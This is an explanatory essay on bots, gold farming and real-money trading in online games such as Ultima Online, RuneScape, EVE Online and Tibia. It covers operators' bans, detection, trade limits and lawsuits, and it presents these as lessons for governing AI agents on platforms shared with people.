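# What bots in multiplayer online games reveal about AI agents in mixed human societies

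## Bots, farming and griefing in online game worlds

A massively multiplayer online game, or MMO, is a persistent world that thousands of players share, usually with its own currency and trade. A bot is a program that controls a player's account in place of a person. People have run bots in these worlds for about three decades, many to make money. The company that runs a game, called its operator, sets and enforces the rules, and most operators forbid bots.

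### How an MMO works

Ultima Online, an early MMO from the American studio Origin Systems, is a good world to learn from because one of Origin's staff wrote a detailed account of its economy, *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online* (Simpson, 1999). An account in this medieval fantasy game cost $10 a month. It let a player keep up to five characters in each of about 14 separate worlds, but play only one at a time; playing two at once took a second subscription. Each character, the figure a player controls on the screen, has possessions, a bank box and skills that rise with practice, so a tailor who sews many shirts becomes a better tailor. Players often kept spare characters, called mules, to take risks for the main one. Other players could therefore learn little from a character's name about the person behind it.

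The world of an MMO carries on when a player logs off. Sinclair, Womack and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges of Securing Massively Multiplayer Online Games* that players cannot "beat" an MMO as they would a single-player game. Players also share the territory, so when one kills a dragon or empties a mine, everyone else has to wait until the server supplies more. They spend much of their time collecting things such as gold and weapons from dead monsters, ore from mines, and hides from animals. Craftsmen turn the raw materials into armour or clothing, and characters can sell, give away or steal almost any item.

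The operator adds to the population characters of its own, which players call non-player characters or NPCs. They include monsters, shopkeepers, guards and healers. An NPC shopkeeper never leaves the counter, so players can buy basic supplies at any time.

Designers call a game rule that creates currency or goods a faucet, and one that destroys them a sink. In Ultima Online, gold entered the world when players looted monsters or sold goods to NPC shopkeepers. It left when players bought from the shopkeepers, with house deeds a large part of the total, and when they paid rent on automated sales stalls. A trade between two players moves gold without creating or destroying any.

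Origin's original design circulated a fixed stock of resources. A broken sword returned its metal to a common pool, which the server drew on to make new monsters and loot. But players hoarded items, and one character kept more than ten thousand identical shirts in a house. The pool ran dry, monsters stopped appearing, and players hoarded whatever Origin added. The designers then switched to an open faucet, letting new resources enter from nothing at a more or less constant rate. Raph Koster, who worked on the game, cites the shortage as a clear case of a broken economy driving players away (Koster, in *Does a virtual economy affect player retention?*).

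Gold in an online game is scarce because the designers decided that players should spend hours getting it. The operator could create a billion coins for nothing. *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy* (Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist, 2011), a study for the World Bank's infoDev programme, calls this artificial scarcity and uses it to explain the demand for shortcuts. It illustrates the typical buyer with an invented 34-year-old who has a busy job and whose friends have moved ahead in the game. Only characters of similar level can usefully play together there, so a player who falls behind also loses the company of friends. *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"* (Heeks, 2008) describes the market as trade between people with more money than time and people with more time than money. In the surveys that Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist collected from Korea, China and the West, between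 22 and 25 percent of players had bought from unofficial sellers.

Real-money trading is the sale of in-game currency, goods or accounts for ordinary money, usually against the operator's rules. The buyer pays on a website, and the seller's character then meets the buyer's character in the game to hand over the gold, or sends it by in-game mail. Farming supplies this trade. It means repeating an in-game task to accumulate currency or goods, by hand or by bot.

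### Kinds of bot

*Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler, 2009) explains that MMOs traditionally distinguish strictly between player characters, which a human is supposed to control, and NPCs, which the operator's server controls. A bot is automated like an NPC shopkeeper, but it occupies a player's place, with a player's right to own and trade, and it acts for a person or company other than the operator, called its principal. The practical effects of this difference depend on the bot's purpose.

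| Purpose | What the bot does | How it differs from the operator's own characters |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Kills monsters, mines, fishes or crafts for hours on end | Monsters are part of the supply that the operator meters out; the bot uses up that supply and keeps the proceeds |
| Levelling | Plays a character through repetitive stages to raise its level or skills | NPC trainers teach on terms the operator has set; the bot gets round the time those terms were meant to cost |
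| Trading | Buys underpriced stock and resells it | An NPC shopkeeper's dealings are a faucet or a sink; the bot's margin goes to its principal |
| Advertising and scams | Repeats sales messages, or lures players into giving up goods or passwords | The operator writes and answers for an NPC's lines; nobody answers for the bot's |
| Combat cheating | Aims, heals or reacts faster than a person can | Designers tune an enemy NPC so that players can beat it; the bot competes as a fellow player with no such tuning |
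| Griefing | Repeats harassment, such as blocking or killing the same people | A hostile NPC is a hazard that the designers put there for players to enjoy; the bot is there to spoil their enjoyment |

One program can serve several of these purposes, but some jobs have been hard to automate. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist reported that paid levelling services still used human players throughout, because bots were not good enough. Yet Platzer, in *Sequence-Based Bot Detection in Massive Multiplayer Online Games*, treats levelling bots in World of Warcraft as a worse annoyance than farming bots. Both can be right, because a customer who pays someone to level a prized character expects more care than a player who leaves a script running overnight. Sellers in World of Warcraft have also advertised by arranging dead characters on the ground to spell out a web address.

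The rules sometimes allowed automation on a player's behalf. About six months after launch, Origin gave Ultima Online players "vendors", automated sales characters that sold an owner's goods while the owner was offline. A vendor sold only at the owner's price, could not buy or haggle, had to stand at a house and charged a fee. The fee depended at first on the raw materials in the stock, so players soon began setting absurd prices that no one would pay and using their vendors as burglar-proof storage. Origin then tied the fee to the asking price, which made this expensive.

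Griefing is play whose aim or foreseeable result is to spoil the game for others. Sinclair and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for targeting other players and damaging their characters or possessions. They list related abuses separately, such as killing the same player repeatedly or stealing the final blow on a monster to get its loot. People do all of this without automation. The wider definition is more useful for bots, because a farming script has no malice, but its owner can foresee that it will strip a hunting ground bare. Players do not always agree on what counts as griefing. One group in Ultima Online cornered the market in magical reagents by buying all of them from the shops, which were the only source. Simpson describes this as the kind of event a designer hopes for, but most of the other players wanted Origin to stop it.

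### From scripts to farming businesses

Bots are older than graphical MMOs. Players of the text worlds called MUDs (multi-user dungeons) first connected through Telnet, a bare text terminal, but soon wrote better programs. Koster's *A brief history of botting* recalls that these programs drew maps automatically and could hold "triggers", which sent a command whenever a certain line of text arrived from the server. A player could type "autohunt fisherman" and the character would walk to its target. Other triggers healed a companion as soon as the game reported a wound. When Koster met Rick Delashmit, later the lead programmer of Ultima Online, Delashmit was running three characters at once, two of which were scripts, including one named Mirror because it did to people whatever they did to it.

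The MUD that hosted Mirror banned autohunting. LegendMUD, another text world, allowed it, but its builders placed rooms with severe penalties along the usual autohunt routes. Administrators objected to scripts because they had tuned their games to a certain rate of play, and scripted characters ran through the content faster and left fewer monsters for everyone else. Players without scripts then felt pressure to use them too.

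The same thing happened in Ultima Online on a larger scale. Skills improved with use, so players had a reason to make shirts that nobody wanted. Many made them in bulk with macros, programs that replay a series of mouse movements and clicks. The game simulated profit and loss for NPC shopkeepers, who stopped buying once their shelves were full. Players reported this as a bug. Those who did not use macros complained about those who did, then used that complaint as an excuse to start. Origin partly gave in by having shopkeepers buy unwanted goods with newly created gold, but it limited them to around ten items an hour so that players could not use macros to make unlimited money.

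Real-money trading made bots a way to earn income outside the game. Heeks traces cash payments between players back to 1987, and the trade took off in the late 1990s, once eBay gave sellers a marketplace. IEEE Spectrum's *Playing Dirty* profiles Richard Thurman, an American programmer who automated the trade early. In 2002 and 2003 he ran 30 cheap computers on Ultima Online, each playing a character by itself. Among other things, the characters bought raw chickens, cooked up to 500 at a time and sold them to taverns. Thurman made more than $25,000 a month at the peak. The article also gives a top rate of $2,400 an hour, which would have brought in that amount in less than half a day, so either the rate did not last or buyers could not absorb the output.

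Organised firms grew up in the same years. American traders began outsourcing the work to Mexico and East Asia in 2001 and 2002, while South Korean internet cafés became farms for the home market. According to Heeks, the number of farms rose from dozens to thousands, starting around the end of 2003. Most of their workers were young men in Chinese cities, paid about $145 a month, often with meals and a dormitory bed. They commonly worked twelve-hour shifts seven days a week. Princeton CITP's *Chinese Gold Farmers*, summarising a 2007 report by the journalist Julian Dibbell, describes the work as staying in one small area and killing the same monsters over and over. At a firm Dibbell visited, the worker got $1.25 for 100 gold coins, the firm sold them for $3, and the final buyer paid $8.

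The number of people who did this is uncertain. The best-known figure, 400,000 worldwide, is from Heeks, who averaged other people's estimates and guessed that China had 80 to 85 percent of the work. Those estimates ranged from 100,000 to 500,000 for China alone, and most had no stated basis. Heeks thought 150,000 was a reasonable minimum and warned readers about the quality of the data. That warning was not always repeated with the figure. Scientific American's *Gaming for Profits*, for example, gives more than 400,000 for Asia as "a best estimate".

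Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist estimated the number of farm workers from player spending. They estimated that players spent about $3.0 billion with unofficial sellers in 2009, and that about $295 million of this went on farm workers' wages. Dividing the wage bill by a year's pay gave roughly 100,000 full-time workers. The result is sensitive to the wage used. At Heeks's $145 a month, the same wage bill would support about 170,000 people. The evidence supports only a rough figure in the low hundreds of thousands.

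It is also unclear how much of the farming was automated. Neumann and colleagues describe humans replacing bots after game operators made monsters reappear in unpredictable places, which simple scripts could not handle. Platzer likewise held that low-wage workers farmed far better than programs did. But an industry expert told Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist that bot farms produced 50 percent of the currency on sale and human farms 30 percent, with the remaining 20 percent coming from thieves who broke into accounts. This is one person's guess, but it fits the economics, since a bot farm needed perhaps a tenth of the staff of a human farm.

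### When a farm pays

A farmer, human or automated, stays in business on one condition. The currency earned per hour, times its sale price, times the hours an account lasts before the operator bans it, must exceed the cost of the account plus the running costs over the same period:

*currency per hour × sale price × hours before ban > account cost + running costs*

Suppose a bot earns 1,000 gold an hour, an account costs $15, and electricity, internet access and a share of someone's time cost $0.10 an hour. The figures in this table are invented.

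| | Starting case | Earlier ban | Lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours before ban | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Price of 1,000 gold | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Income | $50 | $15 | $20 |
| Account cost | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Running costs | $10 | $3 | $10 |
| Profit or loss | $25 profit | $3 loss | $5 loss |

At the starting price, the account has to last 37.5 hours to pay for itself. If it lasts 100 hours, the price has to stay above $0.25. An earlier ban or a lower price makes the business unprofitable, but for different reasons. A ban matters because the farmer must buy another account. If accounts were free, a bot that clears 40 cents an hour would be worth running however soon it was banned. But if the price falls below the running cost of $0.10, the bot loses money every hour, even with free accounts. The calculation also assumes that the farmer sells the gold before the ban, since any unsold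 gold on the account is lost.

Real farmers made the same trade-offs. According to Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist, producers treated new accounts as a normal business cost, and some bought stolen ones, which were much cheaper but might not last as long. Heeks gives the monthly finances of a Beijing firm that farmed World of Warcraft in 2005 and 2006 with ten workers and a manager. It produced 60,000 gold at a cost of $2,790 and sold it at $17 per 100, for a profit of $7,410. It would have broken even at about $4.70, and the market price fell below that during 2007. With the same costs and output, the firm should have closed, but the trade as a whole survived, if the estimate of $3.0 billion for 2009 is roughly right. A farmer could survive the lower price by raising output or cutting costs, and replacing workers with bots can do both.

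### Agents that need no script

Thurman had to find each profitable opportunity, such as cooking chickens, and then write code for the bots to carry it out. Thurman also had to answer when the operator's staff stopped a character to ask whether anyone was there. A language-model agent can attempt both jobs. In such an agent, a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, chooses the actions or writes the code that carries them out. People have been placing these agents on game servers since 2024, and similar agents now shop, post and work on platforms built for humans. Each of these platforms is becoming a mixed society, a shared space in which people and automated actors trade, talk, cooperate and compete.

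Game operators have been trying to govern mixed societies of people and bots since the 1990s, against opponents with money at stake. Their experience may show what to expect from AI agents on other platforms and how to govern them, though the comparison with games has limits. Operators have taken three main approaches. Many try to keep bots out with detection, bans and sometimes lawsuits, which shortens the life of a farmer's account. Some try to remove the profit, for example by selling currency themselves at a lower price than farmers charge. Others allow automated players under rules, as Origin did with its vendors, and then have to keep fixing the rules as players find loopholes.

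## The case for keeping automated players out

Operators that ban bots want a player's rank and possessions to reflect that player's own time in the game. In *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day*, Senior quotes Mark Gerhard, then chief executive of Jagex, the studio behind the fantasy MMO RuneScape. Gerhard wanted one player's half hour to be "equal to everyone else's 30 minutes". He also thought that bots made a social game solitary: "We don't want your computer to play with our computer."

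### Human hours and machine hours

MMO designers make players earn rewards through hours of play. Suppose a sword takes 60 hours of fighting to earn. Gerhard, writing as Mod MMG in *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions*, put the average RuneScape player's time at about two hours on a weekday, so that player needs about a month. A bot that runs day and night needs two and a half days. If the designers double the hours required to slow bots down, the bot needs five days and the average player two months. A daily limit on play would reduce the bot's advantage, but it would also restrict devoted humans, since two of RuneScape's three top-ranked players averaged around 13 hours a day. A farmer could also get around the limit by opening more accounts.

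In EVE Online, a space MMO from the Icelandic company CCP, real-money traders ran macros "23/7" in the best mining and hunting grounds and left other players little chance of making a living, according to Einar Hreiðarsson, a CCP game master quoted in The Escapist.

Bots also pressure players who would rather not use them. CipSoft, the German developer of the fantasy MMO Tibia, acknowledged in January 2009 that some fair players saw cheating as their only way to keep up. De Paoli and Kerr (2011), in *On Crimes and Punishments in Virtual Worlds*, found the same complaint on the game's forums. Ultima Online players had used it to excuse their macros years earlier. An operator that tolerates a few bots can therefore expect more players to start using them.

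These companies accept farming by hand. When the Korean company NCSoft restricted accounts in its MMO AION 2 in October 2026, it told players that long grinding sessions were still fine, according to GamerHeadlines' *AION 2 Account Restrictions For Botting And RMT* (2026). The next month, Blizzard, the American developer of World of Warcraft, told its players that finding efficient farming spots had always been part of the game, as GamesRadar+'s *Blizzard swings ban hammer at World of Warcraft* reported. The principle is that an hour's effort should bring every player an equal return. Wealth will still differ, since someone with 13 free hours a day will always get further than someone with two.

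Some players reply that the effort is not worth protecting. Mining in EVE is mostly pointing a laser at an asteroid and waiting for the hold to fill. A well-known EVE pirate called Tikktokk argued that bots were a symptom of such predictable work, and PC Gamer's *EVE Online devs reveal harsher punishments for botters* called it understandable that people automate it. But the article also defended the chores, because a space battle matters more when the ships took work to build. Tikktokk's argument is a good reason to design better work, but it is less help to players who still mine by hand and find the asteroids gone.

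### Rules and reports

Players must accept the operator's terms before entering a game. Tibia's rule 3c forbade players to manipulate the client, the program that runs on their computer, or to play with additional software. World of Warcraft's licence had a similar term. De Paoli and Kerr note that players who click "I agree" also accept the penalties, even if they never find out what those are.

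Operators now use detection software to find offenders, but for years they relied heavily on staff and volunteers who followed up players' reports. A limited number of volunteer game masters policed every kind of offence on Tibia's 70 or so servers, and they could not keep up. Mod MMG recalled that a ban at Jagex used to take several weeks and multiple reports.

Jagex also made enforcement a public spectacle. Bit-tech's *Runescape initiates bot-hunter trials* describes trials inside the game where players could throw rotten tomatoes at a condemned account and vote on how to destroy it, with options that included crushing and rays of holy light. Regular spectators earned an in-game pitchfork.

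Player reports can help catch bots only if players are willing to make them. Many EVE players believed that CCP ignored their reports. In a leaked recording, the leader of the game's biggest faction told members never to report one another for botting, according to PC Gamer. Kotaku Australia wrote that CCP planned to give players updates on the accounts they had reported.

### Banning at once or in waves

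An operator that has identified a bot can close the account immediately or wait and close many at once in a ban wave. An immediate ban stops the damage sooner, but it also makes it easier for the bot's programmer to work out how the bot was detected. The programmer can change one feature, run the bot again and see whether the account survives. If the ban comes weeks later, along with thousands of others, the programmer cannot easily tell which feature exposed the bot.

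Delaying bans gives bot farms time to profit. The hypothetical farm in the previous section needed its account to last 37.5 hours to break even, and a bot running nonstop reaches that in less than two days. If the operator bans only once a month, an account opened just after one wave can make about $270 in profit before the next. So ban waves alone do little to make such a farm unprofitable. They do more harm to companies that sell bots, which have to convince customers that the software is safe, and to ordinary players who risk losing a character they care about by using bots.

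Jagex later chose a middle course. By Gerhard's account, the company could detect bots within hours by about 2013, but it banned them at random intervals a few days after the first detection. Many players were playing normally by the time they were banned, so they appealed, assuming that Jagex had missed their earlier botting and banned them by mistake.

### Second chances

The size of the penalty has caused as much argument as the timing. In Tibia, a first offence led to a 30-day ban and a warning that expired after six months. Players objected that offenders came back with every level and coin the bot had earned. One forum member compared it to robbing a bank, spending a month in jail and keeping the money. Others wanted to give people a chance to reform, and some pointed out that botters were paying customers.

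CipSoft settled on a compromise in January 2010. It kept the 30-day ban but made the warning permanent, so it would delete the account after any further bannable offence. It also applied the change to people who already had a temporary warning, which some players called unjust. The company still did not take away what the bot had earned.

CCP changed its penalties for botting in *EVE Online* several times. It replaced a lenient "three strikes" policy with a 30-day ban for the first offence and a permanent ban for the second, according to Engadget's *EVE Online's anti-bot policy now two-strikes-and-you're-out*. Real-money trading already brought a permanent ban on the first offence. In 2018 CCP cut the first ban for botting to three days, to give players a "painless chance to mend their wicked ways", and kept the permanent ban for the second offence.

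Many players saw this as weakness. Sveinn Kjarval, CCP's lead community developer, replied that the company wanted to stop the behaviour rather than punish it, preferably without losing the player for good. Kjarval also pointed out that offenders used to get more strikes, and PC Gamer, which had called the policy softer, then corrected that description. But if the two-strike rule Engadget described still applied, the only change was a shorter first ban.

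The policy makes sense for a regular player who tries a mining script. That player quickly learns that CCP is watching and could lose years of progress for a second offense. A professional farmer with disposable accounts has much less to lose, which is presumably why CCP kept the right to ban serious offenders immediately and permanently.

### Unholy Rage

CCP's best-known purge was Unholy Rage, in 2009. The company had spent months studying the sellers of ISK, EVE's currency, and the miners, haulers and mission runners that supplied them. It banned about 3,000 accounts in a test in March. During scheduled maintenance on 22 June, it banned just over 6,200 paying accounts at once.

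CCP reported the results of the operation in *Unholy Rage* (GM Grimmi, 2009). The targeted accounts made up about 2 percent of active registered accounts, yet processor use per user fell by about 30 percent. The Ingunn solar system, previously clogged with automated haulers, emptied out. Large asteroids reappeared where bots had mined them away, and ordinary players began to see mining as a way to earn money.

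The Nosy Gamer's *Happy Rage Against Bots Day* (2012) reports that the average number of accounts online fell by 13.8 percent in nine days, from 31,707 to 27,333, a measurement CCP left out. It concludes that almost one in seven pilots online had been a bot. That is plausible, although human farmers may have played some of the accounts, and player numbers can fall for other reasons. If the 6,200 bans caused the whole drop of 4,374, the banned accounts had been online about 70 percent of the time on average.

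If users fell by 13.8 percent and processor use per user fell by 30 percent, total processor use fell by about 40 percent. On that rough estimate, a banned account used around four times as much processing power as the average remaining account.

Prices moved less than one might expect after the game lost so many producers. One attribute implant, which farmers had supplied in bulk, nearly doubled in price. Its price then dropped for a while when some accounts came back from a temporary ban and dumped their stock. CCP then banned those accounts permanently. Total trade fell by only about 10 percent.

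CCP continued the operation after the first day and issued more than 30,000 bans in all, many of them to repeat offenders, according to The Nosy Gamer. By the end of 2010 players were complaining about bots again, and by the blog's account the campaign failed if its goal was to eliminate them. GM Grimmi (2010), in *Raging on*, wrote that December that CCP was still banning hundreds of accounts a week and that its opponents kept changing their methods. He also claimed lasting progress against spam and account theft. In 2009 CCP had stated two aims, to eliminate the sellers and to make their costs unsustainable. It missed the first. Its reports do not give the sellers' costs, so it is hard to tell how close it came to the second.

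### The RuneScape bot nuke

Jagex tried to stop the bots from working. In a letter to players dated 13 October 2011, which a user reposted on Pastebin.ca (2011), Jagex's chief operating officer, Daniel Clough, admitted that the war against bots was "not going in our favour". Jagex was struggling to keep up with companies that worked only on bots. According to Engadget's *RuneScape* (2012), its programmers would spend days on a change that disabled the bots, and bot makers would get round it within hours.

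On 25 October Jagex released an update called ClusterFlutterer. Many RuneScape bots relied on reflection, a feature of the Java programming language that lets one piece of code inspect another while it runs. A bot could use it to read a monster's position directly from the client, without interpreting the picture on the screen. The update scrambled the client's code so that bots could no longer find what they needed. Jagex explained in *Bot-Busting and Bonuses For All* that it had kept the project secret for most of the year to give bot makers no time to prepare.

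Jagex estimated that the update disabled 98 percent of bots. Senior lists other figures Jagex gave players: 1.5 million accounts banned on the day, 7.7 million since the update, and a 60 percent fall in player activity. The 1.5 million may not be a one-day total, because Jagex had given the same number a week earlier for accounts it had "recently" banned. The fall in activity better reflects what players would have noticed. About 150,000 of the banned accounts belonged to paying members, and Engadget put the lost revenue at $750,000 a month.

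Some weeks later, Clough said that former players had returned and that honest ways of making money were viable again. Jagex was still fixing the lag and slow loading that the update had caused for legitimate players. In an interview for Engadget's *Free for All* (2011), Clough was "extremely confident" that RuneScape would remain free of bots.

Gerhard later wrote that 95 percent of bots had disappeared overnight, but that bot makers had adapted and "within a year they were back up to their old volumes". Even so, this change was effective for much longer than earlier ones, which had lasted only a few hours.

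### Enforcement in 2026

Operators were still making the same kind of effort in 2026. NCSoft announced its restrictions on AION 2 accounts on 11 October, within days of the game's commercial launch. The notice covered bots, macros and other unauthorised programs, as well as organised patterns of play that suggested gold farming and trades that disrupted the economy. NCSoft said it reviewed each case before imposing a penalty and would consider appeals individually. It did not say how many accounts it had restricted, so outsiders cannot judge the effect.

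During the test phase of World of Warcraft: Forever, a new version of the original MMO, Blizzard punished accounts that used bots to collect gold and those that bought the gold or knowingly received it. GamesRadar+'s *Blizzard warns WoW Forever players that its stance on real-money trading* reported on 2 October that penalties ranged from removing the gold to permanently closing the account. One streamer lost gold worth $200. Others said they had not known that the gold they received was illicit, and Blizzard planned to show a warning whenever players traded with strangers.

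Confiscation addresses the complaint from Tibia's players that offenders kept their gains. Blizzard used it again in November, after a couple of hundred players abused a dungeon that yielded more than 100 gold an hour. It locked their accounts, removed the gold and punished the worst offenders, although this action targeted an exploit, not bots. Bots persisted too, and GRYOnline.pl's *WoW Forever już zaczyna mieć problem z botami* reported that they were beginning to trouble the new game's players.

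### Lawsuits and criminal law

A lawsuit can stop a company that supplies software to thousands of accounts, while a ban removes only one account. The leading American case concerned Glider, a program that played the early levels of World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard sent its lawyers to the home of Glider's maker, Michael Donnelly, to demand that he stop selling it. Donnelly asked a court to declare the sales lawful, and Blizzard countersued, as Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011) recounts. The federal appeals court for the western United States decided the case, *MDY Industries v. Blizzard*, in December 2010.

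Blizzard argued that players infringed its copyright whenever they ran Glider, because its licence forbade bots, and that Donnelly's company, MDY, was liable for helping them. The court distinguished between conditions, which limit the permission to use the work, and covenants, which are promises about behaviour. Breaking a condition may infringe copyright, but breaking a covenant is normally only a breach of contract. Adams Drafting's *Another Reason Why It's Important to Distinguish Between Conditions and Obligations* presented this part of the ruling as a lesson for people who write contracts.

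The court held that the ban on bots was a covenant, so players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. MDY was therefore not liable for infringement either. The judges reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement by forbidding it in the licence.

Blizzard had more success with its circumvention claim. It used a program called Warden to detect bots and keep them off its servers, and MDY had redesigned Glider to evade Warden. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, prohibits trafficking in tools that bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Players already had the game's code, pictures and sounds on their own computers, where Warden did not control access to them. But the court found that Warden did protect the game's "dynamic non-literal elements",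 meaning the live experience of moving through the world and meeting its inhabitants, so MDY was liable for selling a tool that bypassed it.

This part of the decision reached well beyond games. The court did not require Blizzard to show that the circumvention led to copyright infringement, and Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Says DMCA Anticircumvention Provision Gives New Access Prevention Right* (2011) describes the result as a new right for copyright owners. The court sent back for trial the claim that MDY had wrongfully interfered with Blizzard's contracts with its players. It declined to consider whether Glider might qualify for an exemption for independently created programs because MDY raised that defence too late, according to Justia's *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc., et al*. The ruling gave operators strong support against bots that hide from detection software, but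 weaker support against bots that merely play.

Jagex won a broader judgment against Mark and Eric Snellman, who made a RuneScape bot called iBot. The grounds included copyright, circumvention, trademark, computer fraud and interference with contracts, according to Jagex's law firm, Banner Witcoff. The Snellmans had to hand over their code, websites and customer details, and the court permanently barred them from playing Jagex games. In a statement that Jagex published, they told their customers that they had been unable to repair iBot since the nuke. The case cost Jagex a seven-figure sum, according to a company press release that Engadget quoted.

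Legal action against bot sellers is harder across borders. Blizzard sued Bossland, a German company that sold a World of Warcraft bot called Honorbuddy, in both the United States and Germany. In 2017 a federal court in California awarded Blizzard about $8.6 million for circumvention of its safeguards. Bossland had stopped defending the case, so the court ruled by default, without testing Blizzard's arguments against a defense. The same year Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that selling bots that bypassed the game's safeguards was unfair competition.

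South Korea has made it a crime to supply such software. Its Game Industry Promotion Act prohibits distributing, or making for distribution, programs that the game company has not provided or approved, if the aim is to disrupt the game's normal operation. The maximum penalty is a year in prison or a fine of 10 million won. The provision applies to suppliers, so operators still have to deal with the players who use the programs.

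### When the bots come back

The main objection to exclusion is that bots return after every purge. In *We Will Always Be One Step Ahead of Them*, De Paoli and Kerr (2010) studied this closely in Tibia, a game with about 300,000 players, during the first months of CipSoft's 2009 campaign against bots. They read 379 threads on the official forums and 442 on the forums of two companies that sold Tibia bots, and they played the game for at least six hours a week. The bot companies sold licences like any other software firm, at €10 a year in one case, and operated legally in their home countries.

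CipSoft banned about 5,000 accounts at the end of January using a new automatic detection tool, and refused to say how the tool worked. One of the companies, BlackD, asked its customers to help find out. It suggested that the tool might search chat logs for the names of bots. That theory failed because one customer had mentioned them thousands of times without being banned, and another had been banned without ever mentioning them. BlackD also suspected that the game's client was sending CipSoft a list of the programs on each player's computer.

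Within days, the bot makers released new versions that varied the timing of their actions to look more human and removed telltale names from the customer's computer. BlackD then asked customers to create fresh characters, play them only with the new version and wait for the next ban wave. The test took a month and failed when CipSoft banned some of the fresh characters too on 3 March.

In late March, BlackD was still promising to stay one step ahead. After a third wave of 5,103 bans on 2 April, it advised customers to use bots on secondary characters instead of their main ones and transfer the gold later. In an informal poll on its forum after the first wave, 34 of 107 people said they had stopped botting because of the bans.

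De Paoli and Kerr concluded that the bot makers appeared to be losing, but their study covers only the early part of the campaign, and they had no count of the bots that escaped. Each wave caught fewer than 2 percent of players, and a year later forum members were still demanding tougher penalties. Even so, the bot makers had no safe product to sell for at least several months, and the risk pushed their customers towards disposable characters. The risk probably did more to discourage ordinary players from cheating than to stop professional farmers, who already used disposable characters.

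Supporters of exclusion can also reply that the number of bots matters even if it never reaches zero. That number depends on how long each one survives:

*bots in the game = new bots per day × days each one lasts*

An operator that can't stop new bots from arriving can still leave much more room for everyone else by removing bots sooner. If 1,000 arrive every day and each lasts three weeks, the game has 21,000 bots at a time. If each lasts three days, it has 3,000 at the same rate of arrival.

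Gerhard described something like this in RuneScape. After the nuke, Jagex banned returning bots faster and faster, and after new detection tools arrived in 2013 their number fell to a "completely manageable trickle". This is the company's assessment of its own work, and that September it also began selling an official alternative to farmers' gold, so bans may not explain the whole decline.

The reply is weakest where accounts are free, because a banned farmer loses little. Clough denied that free access had worsened RuneScape's bot problem, saying that bots affected almost every MMO, whatever its price. But in 2016 EVE began letting people play indefinitely without a subscription, and PCGamesN's *The war behind the scenes of Eve* reports that this gave botters an opportunity again.

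## The case for removing the profit in running bots

Banned farmers come back because players still pay for gold. Opening another account would not be worthwhile if the buyers went elsewhere or the farmer could not deliver the gold. Jagex told RuneScape players in its *Update on our ongoing battle against bots* that "if there is not a market, then bots will not exist."

With this approach, the operator does not have to identify which accounts are bots. A ban needs evidence against a particular account, but a rule about trades or prices applies to every account, so it cannot mistake a person for a bot. Farmers also have little loyalty to any one game. In *CCP's War on Illicit RMT* (2014), The Nosy Gamer expected sellers who found EVE too much trouble to move on to newer games such as The Elder Scrolls Online, and the botters who supplied them to follow. A farm may therefore leave a game that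 is still profitable if it could make more money in another.

Blizzard made the same argument in 2023, after almost two decades of banning bots in World of Warcraft. Its *Thoughts on WoW Token in Wrath Classic* called the fight "an unwinnable war as long as there is money to be made". In the farmer's break-even calculation, bans shorten an account's life, while the measures below reduce what the farmer can earn or sell. These measures have less effect on people who run a bot for their own benefit and never sell anything.

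### Blocking the delivery

Ward (2008) reported in *How cash can change online games* that Jagex had removed more than 525 billion farmed coins, worth about $2.6 million, from RuneScape during 2007. Many gold sellers paid for their accounts with stolen credit cards. Andrew Gower, who created the game, wrote in Jagex's *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A* that without drastic action, the card fines and the loss of honest players might have bankrupted the company.

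A customer who buys gold gives the seller almost nothing in the game in return, so Jagex decided to forbid such lopsided trades. Under its *Trade and Drop Changes*, announced in December 2007, the goods on each side of a trade had to be within 3,000 coins of each other in market value. A player could no longer trade a party hat, one of the game's treasures, for a bucket. Players also couldn't gain or lose more than 3,000 coins through trades in 15 minutes.

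Ward's figures imply that a million coins cost about $5. Delivering them in lots of 3,000 would have taken 83 hours. Using several sellers at once would not have sped this up, because the limit also applied to the customer's gains.

Jagex also closed the other routes for transferring gold, either beforehand or at the same time. Players could lose money to each other on purpose in staked duels, so Jagex capped the stakes. A seller could drop gold for a customer to pick up, so Jagex hid dropped goods worth 3,000 coins or more from other players. The most disruptive change was to the Wilderness, a region where players could kill one another and take what the loser was carrying. A seller could deliver gold by dying there, so Jagex removed that kind of combat from the region.

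The limit applied at once to certain accounts, mostly new ones, and to everyone else in January 2008. By then Jagex had relaxed it for members. Under its *Unbalanced Trade Removal*, the margin rose with the number of quests a player had completed, from 3,000 coins for a beginner to 30,000 for a veteran, and the lower of the two traders' limits applied. Mod Mark's *Trade margin increase* later raised the maximum to 60,000. Because quests take time, tying the limit to them gave established players more room to trade without giving much to a farmer's disposable accounts.

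Jagex's chief executive, Geoff Iddison, said that by February 2008 complaints about farmers were well down and many bot accounts had disappeared. About a year after the change, Gower described botting, illicit trade and card fraud as "MASSIVELY reduced". Both men were defending a very unpopular decision, and the trade did not stop. According to RuneScape Wiki's *Real-world trading*, sellers began asking customers for their passwords and farming the gold directly on the customers' accounts. This made delivery unnecessary, but it also meant that customers could lose their accounts if Jagex noticed. Prices for illicit gold seem to have stayed near their old level.

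### What RuneScape's players lost

Jagex admitted in *A Word About Our Updates* that the change would be tough on law-abiding players. They could no longer give a friend an expensive present, gamble a fortune on a duel or hunt each other for loot in the Wilderness. Crowds protested in the game, and thousands of players reportedly quit. Two years later, Adam Tuckwell of Jagex said in GamesRadar's *All that glitters* that the measures "really hurt us at the time", but he still thought they were right.

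To replace what it had taken away, the company offered new combat games, a way to share the loot from a monster and a way to lend a friend one's skills. Gower conceded that some of the replacements had come too late and that the duelling tournaments had been disappointing. Players also found their own substitute by adding junk to their trades so that the official values balanced. Gower was happy to leave this alone because he did not think gold sellers could use it.

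As the junk trades suggest, an operator that forbids unequal trades has to decide what everything is worth. A gift to a friend, or a collector's choice to overpay for an item, will then look like a violation. In *Digging more into RMT*, Koster questioned whether designers could remove such asymmetry at all.

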